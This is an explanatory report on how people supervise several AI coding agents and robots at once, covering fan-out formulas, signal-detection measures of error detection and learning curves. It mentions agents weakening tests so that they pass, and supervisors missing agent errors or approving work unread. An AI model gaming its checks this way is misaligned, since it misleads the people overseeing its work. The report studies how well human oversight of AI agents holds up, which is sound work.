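# Learning Curves of People Who Supervise Many AI Agents at Once

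## Supervising several agents at once

People who supervise AI agents direct and check the work of robots, drones or software. Each agent works on its own for a while between interventions, so one person can supervise several at once. Supervisors get faster at this with practice, but it is less clear whether they also get better at noticing an agent's mistakes.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer with three tickets (small work orders) to finish: a new feature in the part of an application that users see, a bug in the server code behind it, and some tests. The developer opens three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gives each one a ticket. The bug session stops with a question, which the developer answers while the other two keep working. The feature session then presents its work, and the developer reviews it and asks for a dark colour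 theme. The third session writes tests throughout.

People who run several coding agents at once typically run three. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly work this way. Eight most often ran three sessions, and most of the group ran between two and four, though one handed small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. These interviewees were enthusiasts, but Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. It found that 69% used a single agent, 17% used several specialised agents and 16% used several that overlap or coordinate. Of those with specialised agents, 85% used them daily, compared with 54% of those with just one agent.

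### Supervisory control

Engineers called this kind of work "supervisory control" long before coding agents existed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines the term as what a person does to start, monitor and adjust processes that otherwise run automatically. In the simplest case, an elevator operator sees a passenger coming and presses the button that stops the doors from closing. The term comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

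The strict form of the definition requires the computer to act on new information by itself, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the failure and rewrites its code fits that description well. Sheridan and Hennessy also concluded that, because such systems are complex and partly autonomous, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in them, and might not be able to take it all in even with full access. Long and colleagues cite a measurement that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an adult reads about 5. Three agents writing without pause would therefore produce text more than 20 times as fast as their supervisor could read it.

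Sheridan and Hennessy describe a cycle in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. The supervisor makes small corrections quickly while monitoring, takes longer to move from an intervention to new instructions, and uses what they have learned to change the plans only at long intervals. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening.

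With several agents there is one more job. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, point out that to attend to one robot a person must neglect the others, so the team's results depend partly on how well the person divides time between them. The supervisor's tasks then come to five:

- **Assigning.** The supervisor cuts the work into pieces and gives each agent what it needs to start. Eleven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed split the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One who had let them overlap spent more time reconciling the differences than doing the tasks one after another would have taken.
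- **Monitoring.** The supervisor keeps track of what each agent is doing. Ten of the 14 arranged their screens so that a glance could reach every session.
- **Choosing whom to attend to.** Four signals usually drew the developers in: a finished task, a question, an error, and an unexpected delay. Questions and errors needed an answer at once, and they were also the signals that the developers most reliably missed.
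- **Intervening.** The supervisor answers, redirects or stops an agent.
- **Judging the result.** The supervisor decides whether work that an agent presents as finished is in fact right.

### Keeping agents productive and noticing when one is wrong

These tasks require two abilities. The first is keeping the agents productive, measured by throughput, the amount of work completed per hour under one supervisor. The second is error detection, which means noticing when an agent has done something wrong or is about to. A supervisor can be good at the first and poor at the second. In the opening case, a developer who answered every question within seconds and accepted every finished ticket without reading it would have excellent throughput but catch no errors.

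In an experiment by Long and colleagues, a tool helped developers notice when agents needed them, but it did not clearly increase their sense of control or make the output easier to verify. The tool plans the division of work, logs each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents have finished, stalled or stopped with a question. Sixteen developers worked on two small applications for 20 minutes each, one with the tool and one without. With the tool, they completed 63% more tickets per minute (0.445 against 0.272) and ran 3.25 agents at peak, up from 2.31. They rated how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them at 6.19 out of 7 with the tool and 3.63 without it. Their rating of their sense of control was 4.31 with the tool and 3.94 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Nine of the 16 saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify, four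 favoured the tool and three favoured working without it.

This effect came from a tool, not from practice, and nobody in the experiment had to review code, so there is no count of errors caught or missed. But some participants' remarks suggest how the two abilities could diverge. One noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" when the plan was on the screen, and was less inclined to inspect the work deeply. Two others said that having to switch between sessions and work out again what each agent was doing, a chore the tool largely removed, had helped them remember and scrutinise the work.

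Feedback probably explains why practice might do the same. Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* that a person's intuitive judgment deserves trust only where the environment is predictable enough and the person has had a real opportunity to learn its regularities. Keeping agents busy meets both conditions fairly well. When a supervisor returns to an agent that has sat idle for ten minutes, they can see the delay and its obvious cause, such as an unanswered question, and can do better within the hour.

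When a supervisor approves faulty work, it looks the same at that moment as correct work. The fault may surface weeks later, in someone else's hands, or never. False alarms tend to come to light quickly, because the supervisor stops an agent, investigates, and finds that nothing was wrong and the time was lost. A supervisor who learns only from visible mistakes would learn to object less often, without necessarily getting better at telling good work from bad.

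But experience also teaches people where a given agent tends to go wrong, and a supervisor who handles routine questions faster has more time for checking. Some errors are obvious, as when a test fails. Sheridan and Hennessy expected a supervisor's trust to become more appropriate with time if the system gives reasonable feedback. The benefit of experience therefore depends largely on whether supervisors get such feedback about the errors that matter. Two further processes work against experienced supervisors: the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection as a monitoring session goes on, and complacency, the habit of checking automation less than its reliability warrants.

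### How to measure error detection

The obvious measure is the hit rate, the share of real errors that the supervisor catches. It can be very misleading on its own, since a supervisor who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%. It should therefore be used with the false-alarm rate, the share of correct actions that the supervisor wrongly rejects or stops. Prevalence, the share of checked items that contain an error, describes the agents' work rather than the supervisor, but it affects how the supervisor should behave.

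Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the limits of the senses, combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs of AI systems. The idea is that every piece of work gives the supervisor some impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty work looks worse on average, but the impressions overlap, because some faulty work looks fine and some correct work looks odd. The supervisor objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impression that faulty work makes and the average impression that correct work makes. The criterion is where the supervisor has put the threshold, that is, how much evidence the supervisor wants before objecting. The formulas are

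d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where d′ ("d prime") is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For instance, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A higher c means that the supervisor wants more evidence and so lets more through.

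Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 pieces of agents' work, 50 of which contain an error (a prevalence of 5%). Reviewer A catches 80% of the errors and wrongly stops 10% of the correct work. Reviewer B catches 50% of the errors and wrongly stops 1.7% of the correct work.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 2.12 |
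| Criterion (c) | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| Errors caught, of 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Correct pieces stopped, of 950 | 95 | 16 |
| Verdicts that were right | 89.5% | 95.9% |

A and B are equally good at telling errors from correct work, but B is more lenient towards the agents and lets through 25 errors where A lets through 10. Psychologists would call B's criterion "conservative" because B is reluctant to report errors. B's agents would lose far less time to needless stops, and B gets a larger share of verdicts right. That share is a crude measure, though. Only 5% of the work contains errors, so a person who approved everything without looking would be right 95% of the time, which is more often than A.

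Is B too lenient? That depends on prevalence and on what the mistakes cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for the best threshold:

β* = (share of correct items ÷ share of errors) × (stakes on a correct item ÷ stakes on an error)

The supervisor should object when the evidence is at least β* times as likely if the item is wrong as if it is right. The stakes on an error are the value of catching it plus the harm of missing it, and the stakes on a correct item are the value of passing it plus the harm of stopping it. At 5% prevalence the first ratio is 19. A's rates correspond to a threshold of about 1.6 and B's to about 9.5. A's threshold is therefore ideal if the stakes on an error are about twelve times those on a correct item, and B's is ideal if they are only about twice as high. B's threshold is about right for a typo in an internal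 memo, and A's is about right for a change to a payment system.

Under the same rule, supervisors should object less readily as their agents improve. If the prevalence of errors falls from 5% to 1%, the first ratio rises from 19 to 99, and with the same stakes the best threshold rises about fivefold. A supervisor who follows the rule would then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even with no loss of skill.

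A change in the hit rate is therefore hard to interpret by itself. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that in long monitoring sessions, a loss of sensitivity lowers the hit rate and raises the false-alarm rate, while becoming less willing to flag items lowers both. If false alarms were already close to zero, they have no room to fall, and the two explanations look alike. Reviewer B is nearly in that position and would stop fewer than one of 50 correct items on average. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises a related worry about AI decision aids, using two imaginary forensic analysts whose results look identical but whose systems lead them to decide in different ways. Studies that measure only accuracy or agreement with the AI would miss a shift in the evidence people demand.

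Small samples are also a problem, because a reviewer who catches four errors out of four has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

Several agents at once add a complication that the laboratory version of the theory leaves out. In most detection experiments the observer sees every item. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026)

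 separates two conditions for catching a problem: the signs of it must be accessible and timely, and the person must be able to recognise them. A supervisor with many agents may fail on the first count, because nobody opened the file. Suppose reviewer A opens only 60% of the work and lets the rest pass unread. A's hit rate over all the work drops to 48% and the false-alarm rate to 6%, and the calculated d′ falls from 2.12 to about 1.5. A's eye for errors is as good as before, but spread over more work than it can cover.

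### Three older fields

Studies of people supervising AI programs are recent, and few follow anyone for long. Three older fields have looked at similar work for decades.

In multi-robot control, one person directs several robots that search, carry or explore, usually in simulation. Researchers in this field developed the idea of fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy.

In multi-drone supervision, one operator is in charge of several uncrewed aircraft that fly themselves. The operator assigns targets and routes, checks what the sensors pick up, and steps in when a plan no longer fits.

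Air traffic controllers direct many aircraft at once and keep them safely apart. Each aircraft has its own crew, so controllers are not strictly supervising machines, but they divide their attention much as a person supervising several AI agents does. Controllers also train for years, and researchers can compare beginners with people who have done the job for most of their working lives.

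## How many agents one person's attention allows

Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at once, depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long an agent works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor must spend on it each time it needs attention. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* measures a robot's autonomy by its neglect time.

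### Deriving fan-out

Suppose that an agent works well for 12 minutes, needs 6 minutes of the supervisor's time, and is then good for another 12. Each cycle lasts 18 minutes and takes 6 minutes of attention, so the agent uses a third of the supervisor's time. Olsen and Goodrich call this share the robot's attention demand. Three such agents would use all the time the supervisor has. In general,

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

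If each agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 12 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3 agents. While one agent works alone (the 1 in the formula), the supervisor has time to attend to two others for 6 minutes each.

The formula gives a best case because it assumes perfect timing. The supervisor attends to agent A for six minutes, then to B, then to C, and A needs attention again just as C stops needing it. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, calls this assumption a severe limitation. Operators sometimes stay with a robot a little longer than necessary, or come back late because something else distracted them.

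The supervisor of three agents would also be busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Two agents in the example keep the supervisor busy 67% of the time, so three are too many by that standard.

### Time that agents spend waiting

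When two agents need help at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell, who were studying drones, describe three sources of delay. An agent may be in a queue while the supervisor deals with another. It may need help without the supervisor realising, because the supervisor has lost situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Once the supervisor turns to the agent, it also waits while the supervisor works out what is wrong and what to do. Part of this last delay is reorientation, the time it takes to get back into the problem after thinking about something else.

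Reorientation and decision-making already fall within interaction time. The revised formula therefore adds only the time lost to queues and to lost awareness:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 2 minutes per cycle, fan-out falls from 3 to 12 ÷ (6 + 2) + 1 = 2.5. The supervisor can manage two agents properly, but a third would spend part of its time stuck or performing below standard.

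| | Neglect time (min) | Interaction time (min) | Wait time (min) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 12 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Some waiting | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Some waiting, supervisor twice as fast | 12 | 3 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Some waiting, agent twice as autonomous | 24 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

If agents never had to wait, a supervisor who became twice as fast would go from three agents to five. With 2 minutes of waiting per cycle, the same improvement adds less than one agent, and fan-out could not exceed seven however fast the supervisor became. Practice that only makes each intervention quicker will therefore help less if agents still sit unnoticed.

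The revised formula also has a flaw. It treats each minute an agent waits as a minute of the supervisor's attention. That is fair when the supervisor is idle and has not noticed the problem. But when an agent is in a queue, the supervisor is spending that minute on another agent, so the formula counts it twice, as one agent's wait and as the other's interaction. Cummings and Mitchell meant the result as an upper limit, but where queues are long, it could be lower than the number of agents people actually supervise.

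### Experiments with drones and robots

Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting matters by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine had some piloting experience. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, and people changed the plans when targets or threats changed. Each person had one of four levels of computer support. At the lowest three levels, the person also had to give the orders to arm and fire. At the highest, the computer did this by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

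Most of the waiting came from lost awareness, which accounted for 63% of wait time in sessions with seven changes of plan and 72% in sessions with 13. People forgot to fire on a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without redirecting it. When Cummings and Mitchell included wait time, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the computer support. They attribute the 36% drop, which was for the most automated version, to lost awareness. Automation had removed much of the work, but people still failed to notice when a drone needed attention.

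More support did not always help. One version warned people about busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in evening out their future workload that they lost track of what was happening at the moment. In the harder sessions, their drones queued about as long as those of people who worked from a plain table of times.

These results are rough, since only three people used each version. The software also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so it could have mistaken a person thinking about which drone to help for one who had noticed nothing. Because everybody had exactly four drones, the experiment shows how much waiting lowers the prediction, but not whether the lower prediction is right.

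Crandall and Cummings varied the number of agents by having 12 participants direct two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze, and any still inside at the end counted as lost. Participants chose a robot, gave it a destination and corrected its route if necessary. When the robot reached an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a stand-in for examining what a robot's sensors had picked up. Warnings on the screen showed which robots needed attention.

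People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, and about the same number with eight, so someone who counted only the objects would have chosen at least six. But people lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

The average interaction with a robot was only about two seconds shorter when people supervised eight robots than when they supervised two, but people became worse at choosing which robot to attend to. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot a near-perfect operator would have chosen at each point, and people matched that choice less often as the team grew.

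Neglect time also changed drastically. With few robots, people had time to adjust routes and often interrupted a robot that was doing fine. With many, they sent each robot deeper into the maze and left it alone until it arrived. This is a serious problem for the basic formula, which treats neglect time as a fixed property of the agent. Its predictions rose almost in step with the size of the team that supplied the measurements. Predictions based on teams of six or eight were in the right range, but someone who timed two robots and extrapolated would have been badly wrong.

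The version with wait time gave similar answers whichever team supplied the measurements, but they were all too low. Counting queues twice would produce this error, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. None of the four methods Crandall and Cummings tried consistently predicted the best team size. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme replaced the averages with a simulation based on logs of real sessions. The simulation models how vehicles behave with and without attention, how long the operator takes to choose one, and which one the operator chooses.

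Another group found a somewhat higher limit in simulated search and rescue. In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008), people controlled 4, 8 or 12 robots. Performance improved from four to eight robots and got worse from eight to twelve, while workload rose throughout and performance per robot fell. The group then repeated the experiment and split the task into subtasks in *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots* (Wang, Lewis and colleagues, 2009). When participants did the full task, both setting the robots' paths and working their cameras to look for victims, performance again rose and then fell.

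Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, concluded that navigation limited how many robots one person could supervise, and recommended automating it so that people could concentrate on identifying targets. This suggests that people reached a limit on how many robots they could steer before they reached one on how many cameras they could watch well for victims.

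The research doesn't give a single number for how many agents one person can supervise. Whetten and colleagues report that fan-out in practice ranges from one robot per two or three operators to 12 to 16 robots per operator, and that it depends heavily on how much the robots do on their own.

One person can supervise many more agents when they are organised as a swarm. In OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, one person supervised a swarm of 100 or more drones and ground robots by giving tactics to groups of vehicles, which worked out the details among themselves. The fan-out formulas do not cover this case directly, because they assume that the supervisor deals with each agent individually. A commander who can keep track of three groups of 35 can supervise 105 vehicles. But a commander who watches groups can easily miss a fault in a single vehicle.

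### AI agents

The developers interviewed by Long and colleagues typically ran three sessions in parallel. The basic formula gives the same number when an agent works alone for twice as long as it then needs attention. Excluding one developer who sent small issues to the cloud, the most they reported ever running at once ranged from three to eight. Five of the 14 reported a maximum of five, and only one reported eight. These numbers are close to those from the robot experiments, but that may be partly a coincidence, since attention is not the only limit.

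Software work often does not divide into many independent pieces. In the experiment with the planning and monitoring tool, each application had six tickets. Two changed the same file, and two had to be done in order. A developer who opened six sessions at once would have had conflicts to sort out or agents with nothing to do. Whetten and colleagues use the term "task saturation" for a similar problem with robots, where adding another robot doesn't help because there is no useful work left for it.

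The same causes of delay seem to affect developers. Before the experiment, 11 of the 16 participants said they missed changes in an agent's status, which is lost awareness. Fourteen found it mentally taxing to switch between sessions, and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions, which slows reorientation. The tool was designed to reduce these problems. With it, the developers finished tickets faster and said they would be comfortable supervising 4 agents in future, compared with 2.56 without it. But the tool also planned the work, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from shorter waits.

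The tool made less difference once a developer stepped in. Neither developers' sense of control nor their sense that their interventions had succeeded improved significantly.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a workforce study that Anthropic published in October 2026, found that by August the hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered those of employees six to one. This is a company-wide average, so it does not show how many agents any one person was attending to. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, the study also found that in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the agent spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person.

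If agents work 20% of the time and the other 80% is interaction and waiting, the revised formula gives a fan-out of 20 ÷ 80 + 1 = 1.25. The employee who spoke of an army of Claudes was clearly running more than that. The formula was made for vehicles, and a drone that waits may miss its target or fly into danger. Little is lost when a software session waits, so it makes sense to open more sessions than one can attend to and let some sit idle. The 80% is even less a sign of a problem if it includes sessions that people left open over lunch or overnight. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

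An agent that has stopped to ask a question is idle, but it isn't making things worse. A company could easily cut this idle time by having its agents ask less often. Throughput would probably rise, but employees would see fewer of the agents' decisions before they took effect.

Agents' requests are also hard to prioritize. One engineer in the study compared them to pleas to open a juice box that sound as alarmed as reports of a bleeding finger. In the maze experiment, people chose the right robot less often as the team grew, even though warnings showed what each robot needed. The choice is presumably harder without a reliable sign of urgency, and a serious problem may wait behind several trivial ones.

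Nor could employees make up for this by reading everything. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read what their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the agents' output. Much of it may not need to be read, since agents write a lot on the way to a short result, and a test can sometimes check in seconds what would take an hour to read. Still, engineers have to rely on samples, summaries and automatic checks for nearly all of the output.

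Employees have responded by using Claude to manage Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests and one that reviews another agent's output. As with a swarm commander's groups, this lets one person direct far more agents, but then the person often sees a problem only if another agent reports it.

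### What fan-out leaves out

Fan-out measures how many agents a person keeps busy, so it doesn't show how many errors that person catches. Olsen and Wood showed in *Fan-out* how to measure it from the time that robots are active. Crandall and Cummings point out that this measure counts a robot as active whenever it is doing something, whether or not the work is useful. A coding agent that spends an hour building the wrong feature counts as active for the whole hour.

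Neglect time is supposed to prevent this, because it ends when performance falls below an acceptable level, but somebody has to notice the drop. In the maze this was easy, since a robot had visibly arrived when it needed a new task. A coding agent may misread its instructions after 4 minutes and keep working until minute 12, when it reports that it has finished. Its true neglect time is 4 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 4 ÷ 6 + 1, or about 1.7. A supervisor who measures neglect time by when the agent stops will record 12 minutes and conclude that they can handle three agents. Agents will therefore appear more autonomous when their mistakes are harder to notice.

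This makes it risky to treat long working times as long neglect times. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that some systems of several agents now operated autonomously for hours. They can keep running that long, but their work may stop being acceptable sooner.

Interaction time has a similar weakness. Cutting it from 6 minutes to 2 raises the calculated fan-out from 3 to 7, whether the supervisor has become more skilled or is approving work unread.

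Aiming for the maximum number of agents may also be a mistake. Whetten and colleagues had people search for simulated bombs and mines with 14 robots, either alone or in pairs. Pairs found only slightly more mines, about 30 compared with 28 for a person alone, partly because the easy mines soon ran out. But people in pairs each ran over 35% fewer robots than people working alone and had attention to spare. They answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and felt less time pressure.

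A supervisor would need that spare attention to notice that an agent's finished work is wrong. The experiment did not measure whether people used it this way, and they might well have spent it on more robots if there had been more for the robots to do. The number of agents a person can oversee could be well below the fan-out. Finding it would require counting the errors the person catches in time at each number of agents.

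## The shape of a supervisor's learning curve

A supervisor who has rescued a hundred stuck agents will usually rescue the next one faster than a beginner, and so can keep more agents busy. Psychologists have studied this kind of speed-up for over a century, mostly on simple tasks. Time per attempt usually falls steeply at first and then levels off. Two rival formulas describe this curve, and they give very different forecasts for experienced people.

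### The power law and the exponential

The power law of practice is

T = A + B × N^(−α)

where T is the time that attempt number N takes. A is the time that would remain after endless practice, B is the part that practice can remove, and α sets how fast it goes.

Suppose a supervisor's first rescue of a stuck agent takes 10 minutes, A is zero and α is 0.3. The 10th rescue then takes 5.0 minutes, the 100th takes 2.5 and the 1,000th takes 1.3. Each halving requires the total number of rescues to grow tenfold, so the first halving takes 9 more rescues and the third takes 900.

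Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, attribute the slowdown in improvement to the order in which people learn patterns. With practice, people learn to handle several parts of a task as one "chunk", which is faster than handling each part separately. Small patterns recur often, so people learn them early. Large patterns save more time but come up rarely. A simulated learner that built chunks in this way produced a power-law curve over some 72,000 trials of pressing buttons to match a row of lights. By the same logic, a supervisor would soon recognise a common error message, but might wait months to see the same conflict among three agents twice.

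The alternative is the exponential:

T = A + B × e^(−rN)

On an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same share of the time that practice can still save, whereas under the power law that share keeps shrinking. The table compares the supervisor above with one whose times follow an exponential curve with a floor of 2 minutes (A = 2, B = 8, r = 0.05).

| Rescue | Power law (min) | Exponential (min) |
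|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| 10th | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 100th | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000th | 1.3 | 2.0 |

After 100 rescues, the supervisor who follows the exponential curve will barely get any faster, while the one who follows the power law will still halve their time. A company that assumes the wrong curve could badly misjudge how many agents its experienced staff will be able to handle.

Even the power law implies modest growth in fan-out. In the earlier example, an agent works alone for 12 minutes, needs 6 minutes of attention and waits 2 minutes per cycle. If only the attention time shrinks with practice, at the same rate as above, fan-out rises from 2.5 at the start to 3.4 at the 10th intervention, 4.4 at the 100th and 5.4 at the 1,000th. That is about one more agent for every tenfold increase in practice. Supervisors could do better if they also learned to notice waiting agents sooner,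 or to give instructions that keep agents working longer.

### Why averages mislead

The power law was long preferred to the exponential as a description of learning, but which one fits better can depend on whether the data are averaged across people. Newell and Rosenbloom (1981) averaged each of 15 experiments across its participants and found that the power law fitted better every time. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) examined individual learners in 17 data sets and found that the exponential fitted most of them better. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) explains that both results can be true because people learn at different rates, and the average of several exponentials with different rates can look like a power law.

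Two hypothetical supervisors start at the same speed and have the same floor, the shortest time they can reach with practice. With each attempt, one cuts their remaining time above the floor by 20% and the other by 2%. At first, their average time above the floor falls by 11% per attempt. After ten attempts, the fast learner is near the floor, and the average falls by only 4% per attempt. After thirty, it falls by 2%, because almost all the remaining improvement comes from the slow learner. The average improvement slows as the power law predicts, even though each person's learning rate stays the same.

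The exponential might have fitted better than the power law only because it is more flexible. A slow start in the data would also have hurt the power law's fit most, since it predicts its fastest gains at the very beginning. Evans and colleagues therefore reanalysed the 17 data sets with a method that penalises flexibility, and added versions of both formulas that allow for a slow start. Some form of exponential fitted best in 15 of the 17. In 13, the best curve included a slow start, so that people improved slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

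The power law also gave some absurd values at the extremes. For one person learning a complex sequence of key presses, it implied a typical time of 0.11 seconds after extensive practice, while the exponential implied 1.71 seconds.

These laboratory tasks took seconds, so we can't tell from them which curve fits a supervisor's work over months. Forecasting one person's progress is harder still. In *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications*, Roessingh and Hilburn (2000) had hoped to predict how well trainee pilots would perform at the end of a course, but the power law gave weak predictions when Roessingh built it into a training device. They suspect that earlier researchers got near-perfect fits partly because they took logarithms first, which shrinks large errors. If the formula predicts 50 seconds and the trainee takes 75, the actual time is 50% above the prediction, but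 its logarithm is only about 10% above.

Averages can also mislead when slower supervisors quit. If five supervisors take 10 minutes per intervention and five take 6, the average is 8 minutes. If the slower five quit after a month, the average drops to 6, which looks like a 25% reduction from practice even though nobody has become faster.

The same process could make error detection appear to worsen with experience. If a company keeps the supervisors with the highest throughput, and some of them are fast because they barely read the work, the average hit rate among experienced staff will fall even if no one gets worse. Researchers can avoid both distortions by following the same people throughout and reporting how those who left had been performing.

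### Plateaus, dips and leaps

Individual curves are often much rougher than either formula allows. Destefano and Gray (2016), in *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, had nine students play the video game Space Fortress for 31 sessions of eight five-minute games. The average score rose in a smooth curve that resembled none of the nine players' own curves, which stalled, dropped and jumped.

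In the game, a player flies a small ship around a fortress and tries to destroy it while mines chase the ship. One player's score stayed flat from session 15 to session 18, dropped in session 19 and rose sharply in session 20. In session 19 the player flew and aimed worse than before, which looks like tiredness, but destroyed as many fortresses and mines as before.

Destefano and Gray think the player was learning a new way to fly. A mine appears five seconds after the player destroys the fortress or another mine. A skilled player can destroy the fortress so quickly that no mine appears, and this player had tried doing so much earlier, in game 74. The score fell by about 20%, because mines are worth points, and the player dropped the idea at once. The better method was to weaken the fortress, wait for the mine, destroy it and then finish off the fortress within a second. The player used this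 method far more often from session 20 on. The logs don't record what the player was thinking, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits the details much better than an off day does.

Gray and Lindstedt, whom Destefano and Gray quote, argue that researchers should treat such dips as periods of experimentation. Evans and colleagues say that plateaus tend to disappear in laboratories where people can rest and instructors teach them the best strategy at the start. Supervisors of AI agents rarely get such instruction, since nobody yet knows the best strategy.

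A supervisor might therefore slow down for a week while learning to write automatic tests for the agents' work, and then handle twice as much. But the throughput of a supervisor who stops opening finished files will also rise suddenly, without the earlier dip. A manager can't tell from the throughput curve alone which of the two has happened.

Measuring too infrequently would hide the jump. Roessingh and Hilburn use the example of a trainee telegraph operator who practises for ten hours. Counting correct signals every two hours gives five points that perhaps show a steady rise, while counting every five minutes gives 120 points that may reveal dips and plateaus.

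### Which parts of the work should speed up

Both formulas describe how fast people do a task when the required accuracy stays the same. Evans and colleagues used only the times of correct answers, and Roessingh and Hilburn stress that the power law requires a fixed level of accuracy. The power law also requires that people set their own pace. A pilot flying a standard pattern around an airfield on a controller's instructions takes about as long after a year as after a week. Similarly, practice will not shorten the time a supervisor spends waiting for an agent to finish.

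Whether the same sign always calls for the same response has a large effect on the parts of the learning curve that do depend on the supervisor. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, distinguished two kinds of practice. In consistent mapping, a target is always a target, whereas in varied mapping, a target on one trial may be an item to ignore on the next.

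In one experiment with consistent mapping, four people memorised four letters, then watched 20 pairs of letters, each shown for a fifth of a second, and had to respond if one of the four appeared. The targets always came from one set of nine consonants and the distractors from another, and a tone sounded after every mistake. Over 1,500 trials, the hit rate rose from just over 50% to about 90%, and the false-alarm rate fell from about 12% to 3%. By the formula given earlier, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.2 to 3.2, so these people had become better at telling targets from distractors, not just more willing to respond.

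Varied mapping gave much poorer results. Four other people practised it for 24 sessions of about an hour, improved at first, and made no further progress over the last ten sessions. With varied mapping, people still did much worse when they had more letters to remember or watch, whereas after consistent practice the number of letters made almost no difference.

Some of a supervisor's work resembles consistent mapping, such as noticing a red icon that always means "this agent has stopped" or a password left in published code. Practice should make such signs easy to spot, perhaps even across many agents. But a deleted file may be what one ticket required and a disaster in another. To judge a deletion, the supervisor has to recall what that agent was supposed to do, which will probably still take attention no matter how many deletions they have seen.

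Learning to sort things into groups can still help. In part of the varied practice, the letters formed two fixed groups, though either group could be the target on a given trial. People eventually found it as easy to look for four letters from a group as for two. Supervisors may also learn to sort mistakes into a few groups, such as tests that an agent has weakened to make them pass, and look for a group instead of a long list of separate faults.

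Consistent practice hurts performance when the rules change. After 2,100 trials, Shiffrin and Schneider swapped the targets and distractors in the first experiment. The hit rate fell well below what it had been when the participants were beginners. They had first needed about 900 trials to reach 90%, and now needed about 2,100 to reach it again. In another experiment, people with roughly 20,000 trials of practice switched between looking for letters and looking for digits. Their rate of finding both of two targets dropped from about 80% to 20%. All of them had predicted that the switch would make no difference.

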